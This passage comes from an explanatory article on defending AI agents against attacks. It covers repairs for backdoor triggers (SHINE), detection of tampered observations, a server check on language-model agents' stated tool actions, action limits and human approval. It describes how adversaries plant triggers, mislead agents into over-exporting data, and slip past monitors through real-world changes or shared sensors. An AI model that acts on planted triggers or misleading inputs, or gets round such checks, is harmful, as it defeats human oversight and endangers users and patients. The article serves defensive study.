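The repaired agents did about as well with the trigger as without it. Ordinary retraining helped less and sometimes had side effects. In the running game, it lowered the win rate without the trigger from 49.8% to 38.4%. *SHINE* also did little or no harm to agents that had no hidden trigger, so users can apply it without first checking whether somebody has tampered with their agent.

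Yuan and colleagues prove that the repair won't make performance worse where the trigger may appear, and that performance elsewhere can change only by a limited amount. This doesn't guarantee that the trigger stops working. *SHINE* also assumes a single trigger, which for image patches must have a fixed shape and position. The researchers tried to defeat the method with a moving patch but couldn't train an effective attack, so they don't know how well *SHINE* would work against one.

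A more serious drawback is that *SHINE* works only after the trigger has caused failures. It can work with as few as 20 failed episodes, but that is still a lot in a hospital. A similar search might reveal an accidental weakness, such as the coffee robot's reliance on the sign, but the tests covered only planted triggers.

### Checking what the agent perceives

Repairs cover only known weaknesses, while protecting the agent's sensors can also help against unknown ones. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) describes such a defence for image-based agents. A model predicts the next image from earlier images and the agent's actions. If the images are inconsistent over time, the system flags an attack and the agent acts on the predicted image instead. In tests, agents still performed well when an attacker interfered at a large share of the steps.

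The defence detects tampered signals, but an adversary can change the surroundings without tampering with the signals. The cardboard box in front of Remman and Lekkas's robot was a real object, and later images would have shown it too. A wet floor that looks dry from the start would also raise no alarm. A moisture sensor under the robot would help more here, because the adversary would have to fool it as well as the camera.

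Suppose such protection defeats nine out of ten attempts in the example with 20 decisions. An informed attacker with two attempts then causes an average loss of 10 instead of 100, and a baseline attacker about 1.2 instead of 11.8. The harm added by explanations falls from 88.2 to 8.8, even though the protection doesn't require knowing which decisions are critical. But these averages could be misleading, because an attacker who learns how to get past the protection once can probably do so every time.

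### Checking the agent's claims

An agent that has been misled may give a convincing reason for a harmful action. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, propose a check for language-model agents that doesn't depend on how convincing the reason is. Before it acts, the agent has to state in a fixed format which tool it wants to use, what the action will affect, how risky it is and whether untrusted text played a part. A server compares these claims with the exact command and with its own records of the user's request and permissions. For quantities, it requires

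amount in the command ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount the request allows.

Suppose a user asks for 100 customer records and an adversary gets the agent to export 5,000. If the agent claims to be exporting 100, the server refuses because the command would export more than that. If the agent reports the full 5,000, the server still refuses because the user asked for only 100.

The server can allow an action, refuse it or send it to a person for review. Ordinary permission checks also produce one of these results, and the strictest result applies, so a good explanation can never permit an action that another check forbids. Zhu and Wang also show that an action that contradicts the records in an important respect will never go ahead, provided that every action passes through the server, the comparisons are sound, the records are correct and up to date, and the server repeats the check just before the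 action.

In 136 invented cases, the program refused all 96 with a serious contradiction and sent all 32 doubtful ones to review. A simpler system that accepted any written reason, but still sent high-risk actions to review, allowed 62.5% of the serious contradictions. However, Zhu and Wang wrote the cases to match the program's rules, so the result shows that it works as specified, not that it would stop a determined attacker. They also tried 12 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, a set of security tests for tool-using agents. Existing controls prevented all 12 from going ahead automatically, and the new check added refusals where the attack contradicted the user's task.

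The check might inconvenience honest users. When four language models wrote the required explanations, only 152 of 224 attempts produced the expected results. Mistakes in the form could hold up legitimate work, and an attacker could flood the human reviewers with doubtful cases. Detailed reasons for refusals could also help an attacker find a claim that passes. Zhu and Wang therefore suggest limiting the number of attempts and giving the agent only general error messages, which again restricts explanations.

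The check also can't prevent harm that the user's request permits. If someone asks an agent to tidy a folder and allows it to delete any file there, the records won't show that it is about to delete the wrong one. Similarly, a server can confirm that somebody ordered coffee, but it can't determine whether a robot should cross the lobby unless it has its own information about the floor.

### Limits on actions and human approval

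A fixed limit can reduce harm whatever the agent believes. Suppose the coffee robot must always cross the lobby slowly, with the same effect on time and spills as in the earlier example. An adversary who makes a wet floor look dry then lowers its reward by 0.8 points instead of 5.7. But every delivery across a dry lobby now earns 8 points instead of 9, so the limit raises the average reward only if more than about 17% of lobby crossings are attacks. The better argument for the limit is that people can slip on spilled coffee, and the reward doesn't count those slips.

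A limit that applies only when the floor is wet would not restrict the agent on dry days. But if the limit and the policy rely on the same camera, an adversary who makes a wet floor look dry to that camera can make both fail. The shield in *xSRL*, which replaces actions that seem too risky, would presumably also fail if the adversary altered the readings used to estimate risk.

With insulin, the right limit depends even more on circumstances. A dose that suits a large meal can be dangerous if the patient doesn't eat. A fixed maximum must be high enough for the meal, so it also allows that dose when there is no meal. A stricter limit could depend on the carbohydrates eaten, but then anyone who can enter a false meal can raise it. A limit on the total dose over several hours would catch many small increases that a limit on single doses misses, but it would still have to allow for days when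 the patient needs more.

Developers can also require human approval for the most dangerous decisions. If an operator has to approve only the 2 critical decisions out of 20 and catches 90% of harmful choices, an attack on a critical decision causes an average loss of 5 instead of 50.

The agent shouldn't decide when to ask the operator, though. If an adversary has caused it to classify a wet floor as dry, it detects no danger, so nothing prompts it to ask. A fixed rule, such as asking before every lobby crossing, avoids this problem but interrupts the operator more often. Operators also need their own view of the situation, because the agent's explanation may accurately describe its reasoning even when that reasoning relies on a false sensor reading.

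An agent that has to decide quickly may not have time to ask. A delivery robot can usually stop and wait for an answer, but a car on a motorway can't always stop safely. An insulin controller can't wait indefinitely either, because going without insulin also harms a patient with type 1 diabetes. It therefore needs a safe fallback dose, and the developer has to choose one that an adversary can't use to harm the patient by triggering it repeatedly.
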